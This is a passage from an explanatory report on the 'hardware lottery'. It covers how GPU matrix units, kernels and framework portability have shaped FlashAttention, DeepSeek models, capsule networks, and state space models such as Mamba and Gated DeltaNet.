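3. It computes the exponentials, adds them to the running total, and adds the correspondingly weighted values to the running output.
4. After the last block, it divides the output by the total.

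For example, if the first block of a row has scores of 2 and 4, the running total is e⁻² + e⁰, or 1.135. If the next block has a score of 6, the kernel multiplies the old total by e⁻² and adds 1, which gives 1.154, the same total as processing all three scores at once. In training, FlashAttention also computes the scores a second time instead of storing them. It does more arithmetic than the older software, but on a GPU the extra arithmetic takes less time than the memory traffic it avoids.

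*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that FlashAttention is two to three times faster than standard PyTorch attention. Researchers had proposed many approximate attention methods that needed fewer operations, but FlashAttention made exact attention about as fast. An alternative's early advantage can shrink simply because skilled programmers keep improving the incumbent's kernels.

FlashAttention also has to be reworked for each generation of GPU. The second version did fewer operations other than matrix multiplication and divided the work better among the GPU's cores, according to *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025). The third used the H100's ability to move data while calculating and its support for 8-bit numbers.

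### FlashAttention-4 and the rest of the chip

By 2026, matrix units had become so fast that even transformers had trouble using them fully. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) analysed what happens when Nvidia doubles the speed of matrix multiplication but leaves the surrounding circuits unchanged. Each core of a B200 can do 8,192 matrix operations per clock cycle, twice as many as on the H100, but still only 16 exponentials.

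For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, attention needs about 8.4 million matrix operations and 16,384 exponentials. On an H100, the matrix operations take 2,048 cycles and the exponentials take 1,024. On a B200, both take 1,024 cycles. Although exponentials are only 0.2% of the operations, the matrix units on a B200 are idle half the time unless the kernel runs both kinds of operation at once.

Zadouri and colleagues changed the algorithm in several ways:

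- The kernel works on two tiles in alternation, so that the matrix units process one while other circuits compute the softmax of the other.
- It computes 10% to 25% of the exponentials on the general arithmetic units, using a cubic polynomial. The polynomial's worst error is about 600 times that of the dedicated circuit, but rounding to 16 bits introduces an error more than 40 times larger again, so the difference hardly shows.
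- It skips the rescaling in step 2 unless the new highest score would change the result by a factor of more than 256. The final division corrects for the skipped steps.
- In training, the bottleneck is the fast memory inside each core, which needs 3,328 cycles per tile against 2,560 for the matrix units. Making two cores share their inputs cuts this to 2,688.

The resulting kernel reached 71% of the B200's peak and was up to 1.3 times as fast as the one in Nvidia's library. In October 2026, *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* reworked the same steps again to keep the same matrix units busy.

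Nvidia, meanwhile, doubled the speed of exponentials in a later version of Blackwell and doubled it again for 16-bit numbers in Rubin, which it says helps softmax "keep pace with faster matrix operations". This is a clear case of co-adaptation. Programmers rewrote the algorithm when it could no longer make full use of the chip, and Nvidia then redesigned the chip to speed up the part that was still slow. A method that relied on another neglected operation, such as sorting, would have had neither programmers to rewrite it nor new circuits to speed it up.

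Software for the incumbent also has to be rewritten as hardware changes. Nvidia's promise that old CUDA code will run on new GPUs does not cover kernels that use the H100's matrix instructions. According to Ibarra and colleagues, programmers had to rewrite these from scratch for Blackwell. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, but Nvidia's next generation, Feynman, will again need many new ones. Some of the software that a rival would have to match therefore needs replacing every few years. Nvidia's customers can easily afford this, but the developers of a little-used method may have to rewrite their own kernels for every generation without such income.

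### Models designed for particular chips

Developers now design whole models around the hardware as well. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between GPUs to comply with export rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how this hardware shaped the model's design.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. It has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token. DeepSeek spread 256 experts per layer over eight servers and sent each token to eight of them. Connections between servers were about a quarter as fast as those within a server, so the team restricted each token's experts to at most four servers, which may have ruled out experts the model would otherwise have used. The team also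 compressed the data that attention stores for each token to 70 kilobytes, compared with 516 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and did much of the training with 8-bit numbers.

DeepSeek even gave up a better number format because of the hardware. The team had devised a format that spaces its values logarithmically, and in tests on models with about 7 billion weights, it gave more accurate training than the standard 8-bit formats. But converting numbers to and from it takes logarithms and exponentials, which GPUs compute slowly, and the conversion could add 50% to 100% overhead to sending data between GPUs. Zhao and colleagues write that they validated the format but "do not employ it eventually". This is a small but unusually clear example of the hardware lottery, because the format had already done better in tests and the team identified the circuit that GPUs lacked. They asked chip makers to add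 it, along with more precise addition inside the matrix units.

Sun and colleagues studied the effect of hardware limits more systematically for small language models that run inside cars and robots. They assessed 1,942 transformer designs for Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a chip for such devices, and trained 170 of them to learn how design affects model quality. The best designs had fewer and wider layers than usual. The best number of experts was small when the chip had to read prompts quickly, and as large as possible when it had to write quickly. One of their designs ran as fast as Qwen2.5-0.5B, a popular small model, and had 19% lower perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) after the same training.

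The paper concludes that there is "no universal optimal architecture". Its experiments compared only transformers, on a single chip. They show that the best transformer changes with the limits on time and memory, but not whether a different paradigm would do better than transformers on some chip. The results also suggest that comparing a new method with a transformer on just one chip can mislead, because each may perform better on another chip.

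### What else GPUs run well

GPUs are still far more general than a chip built for a single model. Peake notes that the same GPUs train transformers, render graphics and run scientific simulations. In 2024 NVIDIA listed more than 400 software libraries for its chips, with uses including data processing and search. The company says a server with four Rubin GPUs runs scientific simulations up to four times as fast as NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips.

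A method that cannot use the matrix units is therefore slow only compared with methods that can. Rubin's general arithmetic units alone are about 80 times as fast as the gaming GPUs that trained AlexNet. Researchers can test such a method at a scale nobody could have afforded in 2012, and they should be able to see if it is much better than a neural network at some task.

GPU performance has not grown as fast for some other uses. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, and Rubin's 33 trillion 64-bit operations per second are no more than the H100 offered. Yazdanbakhsh (2025) writes in *Beyond Moore's Law* that chip makers now put AI first even at the expense of scientific computing, and worries that specialised chips may be narrowing the choice of algorithms too early.

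### Whether physics favours matrix multiplication

There is a serious argument that none of this is an accident. Moving data takes far more energy than calculating with it. In 2014, the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz estimated that fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 4. If a chip fetches two numbers and multiplies them once, moving them takes 350 to 700 times as much energy as the multiplication. If it uses each number 1,000 times, moving them takes less energy than the arithmetic. Both operations now take less energy than they did in 2014, but the gap remains large.

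Matrix multiplication allows this kind of reuse because, as matrices grow, the arithmetic grows with the cube of their size and the data only with the square. Patel and Chen give this as the reason Nvidia made its matrix units larger instead of just adding more of them. Google and Amazon also built their AI chips around matrix multiplication. On this view, engineers starting from scratch would end up with much the same chip, and methods that suit it badly would have lost anyway.

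The argument is right about reuse, but matrix multiplication is not the only computation that allows it. In a simulation of molecules, for instance, each atom's position affects the forces on many others, so a chip can fetch the position once and use it many times. In 2008 a machine called Anton, with circuits designed for such simulations, ran them about 500 times as fast as ordinary hardware of the time, according to Yazdanbakhsh. Matrix multiplication also has no special advantage in spreading out the energy used to issue instructions, because any large fixed operation does this equally well. The agreement between Nvidia, Google and Amazon is weaker evidence than it looks, since all three were designing chips for neural networks.

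If physical limits make data reuse more efficient in general, the lottery argument survives for some methods but fails for those that use each number only once or twice. Memory access would limit the speed of such methods on any chip that stores its data in separate memory, so better arithmetic circuits would not help. Speeding them up would require a different arrangement of memory and arithmetic, which some designers of brain-inspired chips have tried.

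It survives for methods that reuse their data heavily but combine it by other means, such as comparing numbers or applying logical rules. On Rubin, these methods run on the general arithmetic units, and at 32 bits they have 1/31 to 1/135 of the speed available to a neural network. The gap is that large mainly because Nvidia gave the space on the chip to matrix units, which physics did not require and a company with a different market might not have done. Number formats also reflect a choice about which methods to serve, since 4-bit arithmetic takes less chip space and energy but is useful only to methods that tolerate rounding.

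Nobody knows how many good AI methods belong to this second group. An AI searching for a replacement for neural networks could avoid the part of the penalty that no chip can remove by considering only methods that reuse their data. It would then have to express those methods as matrix multiplication, accept the speed of the general arithmetic units, or persuade someone to pay for a new chip.

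## Capsule networks and the portability of machine learning software

Some operations run slowly on a GPU even though its circuits could handle them well, because nobody has written a good kernel for them. Capsule networks show how much trouble this can cause. Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google presented the best-known version in 2017.

### What a capsule network computes

A convolutional network detects patterns in an image but records only roughly how they fit together, so it may classify a jumble of eyes, nose and mouth as a face. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) proposed a network made of small groups of neurons called capsules. Each capsule outputs a vector, or list of numbers. The vector's magnitude represents the probability that an object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as position and angle.

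The network combines parts into whole objects by a procedure called routing by agreement:

1. It multiplies each part's vector by a separate weight matrix for each possible object. The result is a vote, a prediction of the object's properties based on that part alone.
2. For each object, it adds up the votes. At first, each part divides its influence equally among all the objects.
3. It "squashes" each sum to a length between 0 and 1 without changing its direction.
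4. It compares each vote with the squashed result and gives more weight to the votes that agree with it. Then it returns to step 2, usually for three rounds in total.

If the capsules for the nose and the mouth both predict a face in the same place and at the same angle, their predictions reinforce each other. Sabour and colleagues' network matched or beat the best results on the MNIST digits and did considerably better than a convolutional network on heavily overlapping digits.

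The problem is the amount of intermediate data a capsule layer has to keep, which an operation count doesn't measure. The last layer of the 2017 network turned 1,152 capsules of 8 numbers each into 10 capsules of 16 numbers, one for each digit. An ordinary layer with the same 9,216 inputs and 160 outputs would have the same number of weights, about 1.5 million, and need as many multiplications to apply them. But the ordinary layer adds up the products immediately and writes only 160 numbers per image. The capsule layer produces 11,520 votes, containing 184,320 numbers, and has to keep them separate until routing has determined how much weight to give each vote. Each round of routing uses all of these numbers again.

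This makes the arithmetic intensity very low. Each number in a vote takes about 16 operations to compute and, at 16 bits, two bytes to store, so a kernel that writes the votes to memory does at most 8 operations per byte. Nvidia's Rubin needs about 180 operations per byte at that precision to keep its matrix units busy. A fast kernel would have to keep the votes on the chip or recompute them in each round, much as FlashAttention does with its grid of scores. Such a kernel might well be possible, but somebody would have to design it.

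### Why existing kernels did not fit

In *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google described running into this problem with a later version, the convolutional capsule network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image. An ordinary convolution can be written as seven nested loops over dimensions such as the image's rows and columns and the patterns to look for. If each capsule holds a small matrix instead of a single number, multiplying these matrices adds three more loops. Programmers had spent years tuning kernels for the seven-loop version, and those kernels could not run the ten-loop version. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) also attributes the slowness of capsule convolutions to frameworks optimised for single neurons as the basic unit.

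According to Adrian Colyer's blog summary of the paper, Barham and Isard found that convolutional capsules ran reasonably well on CPUs. This was little help because nearly all machine learning research uses accelerators. Barham and Isard had two options for running the capsules on accelerators.

The first was to have a compiler generate a new kernel. Compilers of this kind try many ways of dividing up the work and keep the fastest, but in 2019 they could handle only small pieces of code and often produced slow kernels. In one test on an ordinary convolution, an hour's search produced a kernel that ran at one-eighth of peak performance. But for capsules, Facebook's Tensor Comprehensions took about 17 minutes to find a kernel that was faster than a hand-tuned CUDA kernel. A model may need many kernels, though, and a researcher who changes the operation has to repeat the search.

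The second option was to build the capsule operation out of functions that TensorFlow and PyTorch already had. This was the easiest option and performed best in both frameworks. However, the program had to copy and rearrange the data to suit each function, and it moved about 100 times as much data as the calculation needed.

*Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey of the field, reports that Barham and Isard's capsule model needed about a quarter as many operations as their convolutional network and had one-sixteenth as many weights. The capsule model still ran significantly slower and ran out of memory at much smaller model sizes. In the running-time formula, capsules therefore had an algorithmic advantage of about 4 but a hardware penalty greater than 4.

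Other measurements support this. *CapsAcc* (2018), which proposed a special chip for capsule networks, timed the 2017 network on a GPU and found the final capsule layer about 10 times slower than the layers before it. The slowest step was squashing. *CapsAcc* concludes that the GPU lacked arithmetic power, but squashing 10 vectors of 16 numbers takes only a few hundred operations per image. Most of the time was probably spent launching many tiny kernels, which better software could avoid.

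Part of the fix was also fairly easy. *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions* (Nair and Jiang, 2018) reports that replacing parts of a capsule network with automatically generated kernels made training 2.2 times faster. The work came about half a year after capsule networks had attracted wide attention, and Nair and Jiang, both at Princeton, believed their version was the fastest in PyTorch. So at least half of the original running time was due to unoptimised software.

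### Frameworks built around a few kernels

Barham and Isard traced the problem to a series of individually reasonable decisions. Accelerators are hard to program well, so the engineers who support them concentrate on a few large kernels, such as convolution and matrix multiplication. Framework designers build their software around those kernels. Researchers write models that use them, and the engineers look at the popular models to decide what to optimise next. Barham and Isard complained that the field kept improving on "5-year-old benchmarks" while new ideas became harder to try.

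Code that uses operations outside this small set meets what they called a "performance cliff". It still works, but its speed drops suddenly rather than in proportion to how unusual the idea is. The original capsule network was a modest departure by most standards. It was a neural network trained by gradient descent, and most of its arithmetic was multiplication and addition.

Even changes that don't affect the calculation can be difficult. Barham and Isard wanted to label the dimensions of a data grid with names such as "height" and "colour" instead of relying on their order. Existing kernels require a fixed order, so a framework with named dimensions would need kernels that accept any order. Few engineers had reason to write such kernels, because no popular framework could use them. Fixed orders also slow down whole programs, because each kernel uses the layout that is best for that kernel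 alone, and the framework has to rearrange the data between neighbouring kernels whose layouts differ.

Their remedy was a language in which researchers write the loops of a calculation directly, with a compiler that quickly turns those loops into adequate code for any accelerator. Most work since then has taken roughly this approach.

### Whether capsule networks would otherwise have won

None of this shows that capsule networks were a better idea. They attracted plenty of research despite being slow, and *Learning with Capsules* lists good results in medical imaging, machine fault diagnosis and the detection of forged video, mostly on small datasets. On one collection of satellite-style images with many colour bands, a capsule network scored 96.27% and the best convolutional network scored 95.63%. Such results suggest that capsule networks are useful for problems with little data, but a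 small lead on a specialised dataset is weak evidence of how they would perform with millions of images.

Some weaknesses of capsule networks were unrelated to kernels. By the survey's estimate, a standard capsule network would need about 2 quadrillion weights to process 512 by 512 pixel images, because every part has its own matrix for every object. Researchers reduced this to 1.5 million by letting parts vote only for nearby objects and by sharing weights, which changed the method rather than the software.

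Researchers have also disputed the claim that capsule networks are more robust than convolutional networks. Under a standard attack that alters images to fool a network, a capsule network kept 17.3% accuracy while a convolutional network fell to zero, but an attack aimed at the capsule network's voting procedure cut its accuracy to 4.83%. *Capsule Network Is Not More Robust Than Convolutional Network* (2021) bases the conclusion in its title on a component-by-component comparison of the two designs.

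According to the survey, capsules could still prove important, but nobody can properly test them at scale until the software and hardware improve. The survey also points out that routing resembles attention in transformers, since both give more weight to vectors that agree. Attention does this with large matrix multiplications and no repeated rounds. The best part of the idea may have succeeded in a form that suited GPUs, in which case little was lost. Or routing may offer something attention lacks, and comparing a well-optimised method with a badly optimised one cannot settle which is true.

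### Moving ordinary functions between chips

Barham and Isard had studied one unusual model. In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh, Hooker and colleagues tested whether a framework's ordinary functions work on more than one kind of chip.

"The Grand Illusion: The Myth of Software Portability and Implications for ML Progress" ranked every function in TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX by how often it appears in public Python code. The study took the 20 most used functions from each framework and five random ones from each tenth of the ranking. After it dropped those it could not test, 63 to 65 remained per framework. It ran the frameworks' own tests for these functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a Google v3-8 TPU, and counted a function as a partial failure if only some of its tests worked.

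| Framework | Failed partly or wholly on GPU | Failed partly or wholly on TPU | Slower on TPU than on GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% | 96% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% | 100% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% | 8% |

The last column covers only functions that ran on both chips. Of the 43 such functions in PyTorch, 35 (81.4%) were more than 10 times slower on the TPU. Sorting slowed the most, from 0.16 to 948 milliseconds, or about 6,000 times. In JAX, 56 of 61 functions (91.8%) were faster on the TPU.

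The comparison between frameworks is more informative than the one between chips because all three frameworks ran on the same TPU, so most of the difference between PyTorch and JAX must come from software. Google had built JAX around XLA, the compiler that produces code for TPUs, whereas PyTorch's TPU support came later, in a separate library. A researcher using PyTorch in 2023 could easily have mistaken this software problem for a flaw in the TPU itself.

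Popular functions were generally no more portable than rare ones, although Mince and colleagues had expected them to be, since more people would benefit from fixing them. On TPUs, 46% of PyTorch's most used functions failed, compared with 44% of all those tested, and on GPUs TensorFlow's most used functions failed more often than the rest. PyTorch on GPUs was an exception, as none of its most used functions failed. The overall result is surprising if one expects demand alone to get software written, but the groups of popular functions were small, some with fewer than 20.

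The slowdowns are a much less reliable guide to real work. The tests finish in a fraction of a second, so fixed overhead, such as compiling a kernel or sending data to the TPU, can take much longer than the calculation itself. Training a model runs the same operations millions of times but incurs most of this overhead only once, a difference that Mince and colleagues acknowledge. PyTorch's convolution test, which took 46 milliseconds on the GPU, was only 1.5 times slower on the TPU.

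Some of the failures would not matter in practice either. One was TensorFlow's `numpy_function`, which lets a program call ordinary Python code, something an accelerator cannot run. About a fifth of the failures in TensorFlow and PyTorch occurred because the TPU uses a less precise number format than the tests assumed. The most common cause in TensorFlow and JAX was that nobody had written a kernel for the operation on that chip, which is a more serious problem.

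### Compilers and tile-based languages

Both studies describe software that has since changed a great deal. Mince and colleagues tested PyTorch 1.12, from 2022. The next major version, in 2023, added a compiler called `torch.compile`. It records a model's whole sequence of operations before running them, instead of running the model one function at a time. Where it can, it fuses neighbouring operations into a single kernel so that intermediate results stay on the chip. For example, squashing a vector involves squaring, adding, taking a root and dividing, and the compiler can combine these steps into one kernel without the researcher's help.

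Most of the GPU kernels it generates are in Triton, a language that OpenAI released in 2021. In CUDA, a programmer has to specify what each of thousands of threads does, including which numbers it loads and when it waits for the others. Triton lets the programmer write operations on whole blocks of numbers, such as loading two blocks, multiplying them and storing the result. The compiler then divides the work among the threads and manages the movement of data. The same code can run on Nvidia and AMD chips. Google's Pallas does a similar job for TPUs.

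These tools come fairly close to what Barham and Isard asked for, but portable code is still slower than code written for one chip. AMD measured the difference in 2026 when it wrote the same attention kernels in three languages for its MI355X GPU. For the most complicated type of attention, the forward pass took 0.87 milliseconds in Triton and 0.53 in FlyDSL, which gives the programmer finer control of AMD chips. The backward pass, which training needs, took 5.93 milliseconds in Triton and 2.55 in FlyDSL. The Triton versions therefore took 1.6 to 2.3 times as long, which is much smaller than the factor of 8 that Barham and Isard reported, although the comparison is rough because the operations are different.

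The fastest kernels still tend to be the least portable. *CompoundingKernel* (2026), a paper about AI agents that write kernels for Nvidia's B200, reports that 74 of the 78 top-ranked kernels in November 2026 were in CUDA C++ and none were in Triton.

Compilers are also much better at fusing a sequence of steps than at finding a different sequence. People had to discover FlashAttention's way of computing softmax before any compiler could use it, and capsule routing might need a similar trick. Tile-based languages would at least make such a trick quick to test.

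### PyTorch on TPUs in 2026

Seven years after Barham and Isard's paper, running PyTorch on TPUs still took extra work. Google engineer Lee Howes told The Stack that access to TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult". Parts of PyTorch/XLA, the older software, called JAX functions, and the PyTorch developers relied on special Pallas kernels for efficient attention.

Google is replacing it with TorchTPU. Google's *TorchTPU* announcement says developers should be able to run an existing PyTorch program by changing the device to "tpu", without altering the core logic. In *TorchTPU* (2026), a set of slides from April, this was still a goal. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, the software was in private beta in early September, with a public release planned for mid-October. By then it could already run Qwen3.5 397B, a large Chinese language model, on Google's latest TPUs.

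If TorchTPU works as planned, most of the failures that Mince and colleagues found in PyTorch should disappear. Custom kernels will remain a problem, because they still have to be written separately for TPUs. People who want to run a standard transformer on a different chip will therefore benefit most.

This took a strikingly long time, given that PyTorch is the most widely used framework in AI research, TPUs are the best-known alternative to GPUs, and Google is one of the richest companies in the world. But Google's own researchers used JAX, so it had less reason to hurry. Smaller chip programmes face the same task with fewer potential users. IBM Research's *Building PyTorch-native support for the IBM Spyre Accelerator* (2026) describes extending PyTorch's compiler to a chip with a different design in an ecosystem "largely shaped by GPUs".

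### Porting DeepSeek-V4-Flash to AMD

Much smaller departures from the norm than capsules can still require a lot of new software. In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts transformer with 284 billion weights, of which it uses 13 billion per token. Later that year AMD published an account of how its engineers got the model to train on MI355X GPUs. They started from Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used open-source software for training large transformers, and found that each of the model's main novelties broke an assumption in the code:

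- **Attention.** Megatron-LM expects every layer to use the same kind of attention, and V4-Flash has three. Two layers look only at the last 128 tokens. Another 21 merge the text into overlapping groups, one for every four tokens, and pick the 512 most relevant. The other 20 merge every 128 tokens and use all the results. With a text of a million tokens, each token therefore consults about 640 or 7,900 entries instead of a million.
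- **Connections between layers.** A normal transformer adds each layer's output to its input. V4-Flash keeps four parallel versions of the data and mixes them with a 4 × 4 matrix, which it first adjusts by rescaling the rows and columns in turn, 20 times over.
- **Choice of experts.** The first three layers assign tokens to experts by a fixed formula instead of a learned one, and the rest use a new scoring function.

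AMD says that, individually, "none of these changes is exotic". Each can run as a series of standard PyTorch operations, and AMD's first working version did that. That version was slow for much the same reason as the capsule networks of 2019. For example, rescaling the 4 × 4 matrix took 39 kernels, each fetching 16 numbers from memory for each token, doing a trivial calculation and writing the result back. The engineers replaced them with a single kernel that keeps the matrix on the chip throughout.

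They measured the effect of each group of changes on 32 GPUs:

| Version | Trillion operations per second per GPU | Gain over previous version |
|---|---|---|
| All optimisations switched off | 440 | |
| Small operations fused into larger kernels | 875 | 99% |
| Attention kernels written for AMD chips | 954 | 9% |
| Faster kernels for the experts | 1,167 | 22% |
| Work divided better among GPUs, less recomputation | 1,379 | 18% |

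The final version is 3.1 times as fast as the first, but only part of the speedup comes from handling the model's novel features better. The last row has little to do with the model's design, and some of the fused operations, such as the one that keeps numbers in a normal range, occur in nearly every transformer. The unusual operations probably slowed the model by a factor of about 2 until somebody wrote kernels for them. AMD gives no comparison with Nvidia GPUs, and many of the same kernels would have been necessary there too, since the assumptions built into Megatron-LM do not depend on the chip.

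Nearly all the fused kernels in the second row are written in Triton. The attention kernels written for AMD chips were up to 2.3 times as fast as the Triton versions but added only 9% to overall speed, because attention is only part of the running time. The largest gain therefore came from code in a portable language, and most of what a new architecture loses at first may be recoverable without expert knowledge of a particular chip. `torch.compile` can fuse operations automatically, but AMD's engineers wrote the fused kernels by hand and replaced at least one compiled version with their own.

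The port was also incomplete when AMD published these figures. Each run lasted 10 training steps, forced an even spread of tokens among the experts, and used an older method of updating the weights than DeepSeek had. The runs also did not train the component that picks the 512 most relevant groups, which AMD says is required when training a model from scratch. The figures therefore measure kernel speed rather than a finished training run.

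AMD had a commercial reason to do this, since customers are unlikely to buy a GPU that runs popular new models badly. DeepSeek's reputation was enough to get AMD's engineers working on V4-Flash within months. Capsule networks also had a famous inventor, but no product depended on them, and academics and researchers who wanted to study something else did much of the work of speeding them up.

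## State space models and decision trees rewritten as matrix multiplication

When a method runs badly on GPUs, its developers can sometimes rewrite it so that most of the work becomes matrix multiplication, without needing a new chip or special kernels from a vendor. Researchers did this for state space models in 2024, and closely related layers now do most of the text processing in some large deployed language models. Decision trees can also be rewritten as matrix multiplications, but much less efficiently.

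### A running summary of the text

A state space model reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size, called its state. For each token, it updates the state and then reads an output from it:

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜhₜ

Here xₜ is the current input, hₜ the state and yₜ the output. A determines how much of the old state carries over, B how the input changes the state, and C how the state determines the output. In the simplest case the state is a single number and the update is hₜ = (1 − g)hₜ₋₁ + gxₜ, with g between 0 and 1. The state stays the same when g is 0 and is replaced by the current input when g is 1.

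The computation in a state space model grows in proportion to the length of the text, as in older recurrent networks, whereas the number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the length. Attention also has to store data for every earlier token. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Olmo Hybrid* that, for a text of about 32,000 tokens, an attention layer in a model with 7 billion weights stores 121 times as much data as a layer with a fixed-size state.

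Older recurrent networks had to process a text in order because they passed their state, a running summary of the text, through a nonlinear function at every step. A state space model updates its state using only multiplication and addition, so a computer can regroup the work, much as several people can each add up part of a long column of numbers and then combine their subtotals.

### Mamba's scan

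Before 2023, state space models used the same settings, A, B and C, for every token. This made them equivalent to a convolution, which GPUs can compute for the whole text at once, but it prevented them from storing some tokens and ignoring others based on their content. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, demonstrated this limitation with a task in which the model must copy certain tokens scattered at random among irrelevant ones. A model with fixed settings scored 18.3%. Letting the settings depend on the current token raised the score to 97.0%, with no other change to the design.

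The change ruled out the convolution, so Mamba uses a scan, which computes a running total at every position. In an example from *SSM-RDU* (2025), a paper about hardware for such models, the scan of 2, 4, 6 and 8 is 0, 2, 6 and 12, where each result is the sum of the numbers before it. A parallel scan first combines neighbouring numbers, then neighbouring pairs, then groups of four, so a million numbers need about 20 rounds instead of a million steps.

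Gu and Dao wrote a kernel that keeps the model's states in the chip's fast memory and writes only the results to slower memory. A simple program would write the state for every token to slower memory, and the states are many times larger than the inputs and outputs. The kernel recomputes the states when training needs them, much as FlashAttention recomputes attention scores. Their kernel ran up to three times as fast as earlier methods on Nvidia's A100.

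Mamba generated text at five times the rate of transformers of similar size. The version with 2.8 billion weights averaged 63.3% on a set of language tests, while Pythia, a transformer with 6.9 billion weights, averaged 61.7%. But Pythia was a fairly weak baseline. In models of up to 1.3 billion weights, Mamba only matched a better transformer recipe.

Mamba was still at a serious disadvantage in training because its scan cannot use matrix units. It also slowed down in proportion to the size of its state, which discouraged researchers from enlarging the state to improve the model's memory.

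### Mamba-2's blocks

*Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) removed this handicap five months later by restricting the model. Mamba lets each number in the state fade at its own rate, while Mamba-2 makes large groups of numbers share one rate, which can still change from token to token. An early token's influence on a later one is then how well the later token's C matches the earlier token's B, multiplied by how much the state has faded in between. One matrix multiplication computes the matches for all pairs of tokens, and the computer then multiplies each match by the corresponding amount of fading.

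Doing this for every pair in a long text would bring back the quadratic cost, so Mamba-2 does it only within short chunks. Suppose the inputs are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the state is a single number that halves at each step, and the model outputs the state unchanged. Working one step at a time gives 2, 5, 8.5 and 12.25. With two chunks of two tokens, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The computer treats each chunk as if the text began there. In each chunk, the second output is the second input plus half the first, so the chunks give (2, 5) and (6, 11).
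2. It computes the state in which each chunk would end, which is 5 for the first and 11 for the second.
3. It passes states from chunk to chunk. The second chunk really begins with a state of 5. If there were a third chunk, it would receive 11 plus a quarter of 5, or 12.25.
4. It adds what the inherited state contributes. The 5 has halved to 2.5 by the third token and to 1.25 by the fourth, so the outputs become 8.5 and 12.25, the same as before.

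In a real model, steps 1, 2 and 4 consist mostly of matrix multiplications, and the computer can do them for all chunks at once. Only step 3 is still a scan. The code Dao and Gu published uses chunks of 64 tokens, so this scan is 64 times shorter than Mamba's.

The block method does more arithmetic than the step-by-step method, about 8 operations for every 5 when the chunk length equals the state size, according to the later Mamba-3 paper. It still ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's scan, and the state could be eight times as large with little slowdown. It was faster than the FlashAttention-2 kernel on sequences from about 2,000 tokens, and six times as fast at 16,000.

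Dao and Gu say the restriction slightly reduces expressive power, but in their tests the larger state made up for it. Mamba-2 averaged 60.2% with 2.7 billion weights, compared with 59.9% for Mamba and 60.2% for a transformer trained on the same data. But Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026) say in *Mamba-3* that Mamba-2 performs worse than Mamba when both are set up to generate text equally fast.

State space models had already lost another ability before Mamba-2. Early versions used complex numbers, which let the state rotate as well as decay. Mamba dropped complex numbers for language modeling, and Mamba-2 did not bring them back. A state that can only decay cannot flip back and forth between two values, so Mamba-2 fails at the simple task of telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, which a small recurrent network of the older kind can do.

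### Linear attention and Gated DeltaNet

Other researchers reached nearly the same design by starting from attention. Ordinary attention multiplies queries by keys, applies softmax, and multiplies the result by the values. Without softmax, the computer can multiply the keys by the values first. Their product is a small matrix S, which works as a memory of fixed size:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜqₜ

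Here q, k and v are the current token's query, key and value, o is the output, and vₜkₜᵀ is the grid formed by multiplying every number in v by every number in k. This is called linear attention because the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text. Mamba-2 does essentially the same thing, but also makes the contributions of earlier tokens fade.

Plain linear attention predicts text much worse than a transformer, partly because it can only add to its memory. If a key first comes with the value 3 and later with the value 5, the memory returns 8. DeltaNet, from 2021, first looks up what the memory returns for the key and then writes only a correction. At half strength, the correction moves the stored value from 3 to 4, and at full strength to 5. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined this with the fading of Mamba-2:

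Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The number α controls how fast the whole memory fades, β sets the strength of the correction, and I is the matrix that leaves its input unchanged. The result, Gated DeltaNet, beat both its predecessors on a range of language tests.

DeltaNet overcame its disadvantage in the hardware lottery without new hardware. Each correction to its memory depends on what the memory already contains, so the method seemed to require running one step at a time. Yang and colleagues write that it "received limited attention due to computational inefficiency" until a block algorithm appeared in 2024. That algorithm relies on a 1985 method for combining matrix products and, unlike Mamba-2, computes the original update exactly. The delay of about three years occurred because researchers had not found the right algebra, which they could in principle have found in 2021.

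### Mamba-3 and the cost of generating text

Block algorithms speed up training and prompt processing, but not text generation. The model has to fetch and update its whole state for each token it generates. Lahoti and colleagues put the arithmetic intensity of this step at about 2.5 operations per byte, while an H100 needs about 295 to keep its matrix units busy. Serving more users at once does not raise the intensity, because each user has a separate state.

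Mamba-3 puts the idle matrix units to use. One version writes four inputs into the state at each step instead of one, which turns the update into a small matrix multiplication. It does up to four times as much arithmetic as Mamba-2 in about the same time, although the training kernels take up to twice as long. Mamba-3 also brings back rotation, using a technique that transformers use to mark the positions of tokens. Mamba-3 solves the odd-or-even task perfectly, as does a variant of Gated DeltaNet that allows stronger corrections.

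Lahoti and colleagues trained all these designs in the same way, with 1.5 billion weights each:

| Model | Average on language tests | Extracting facts from documents (FDA test) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 55.4% | 58.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 55.7% | 23.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.8% | 28.3% |
| Mamba-3 | 56.4% | 23.4% |
| Mamba-3, four inputs per step | 57.6% | 29.3% |

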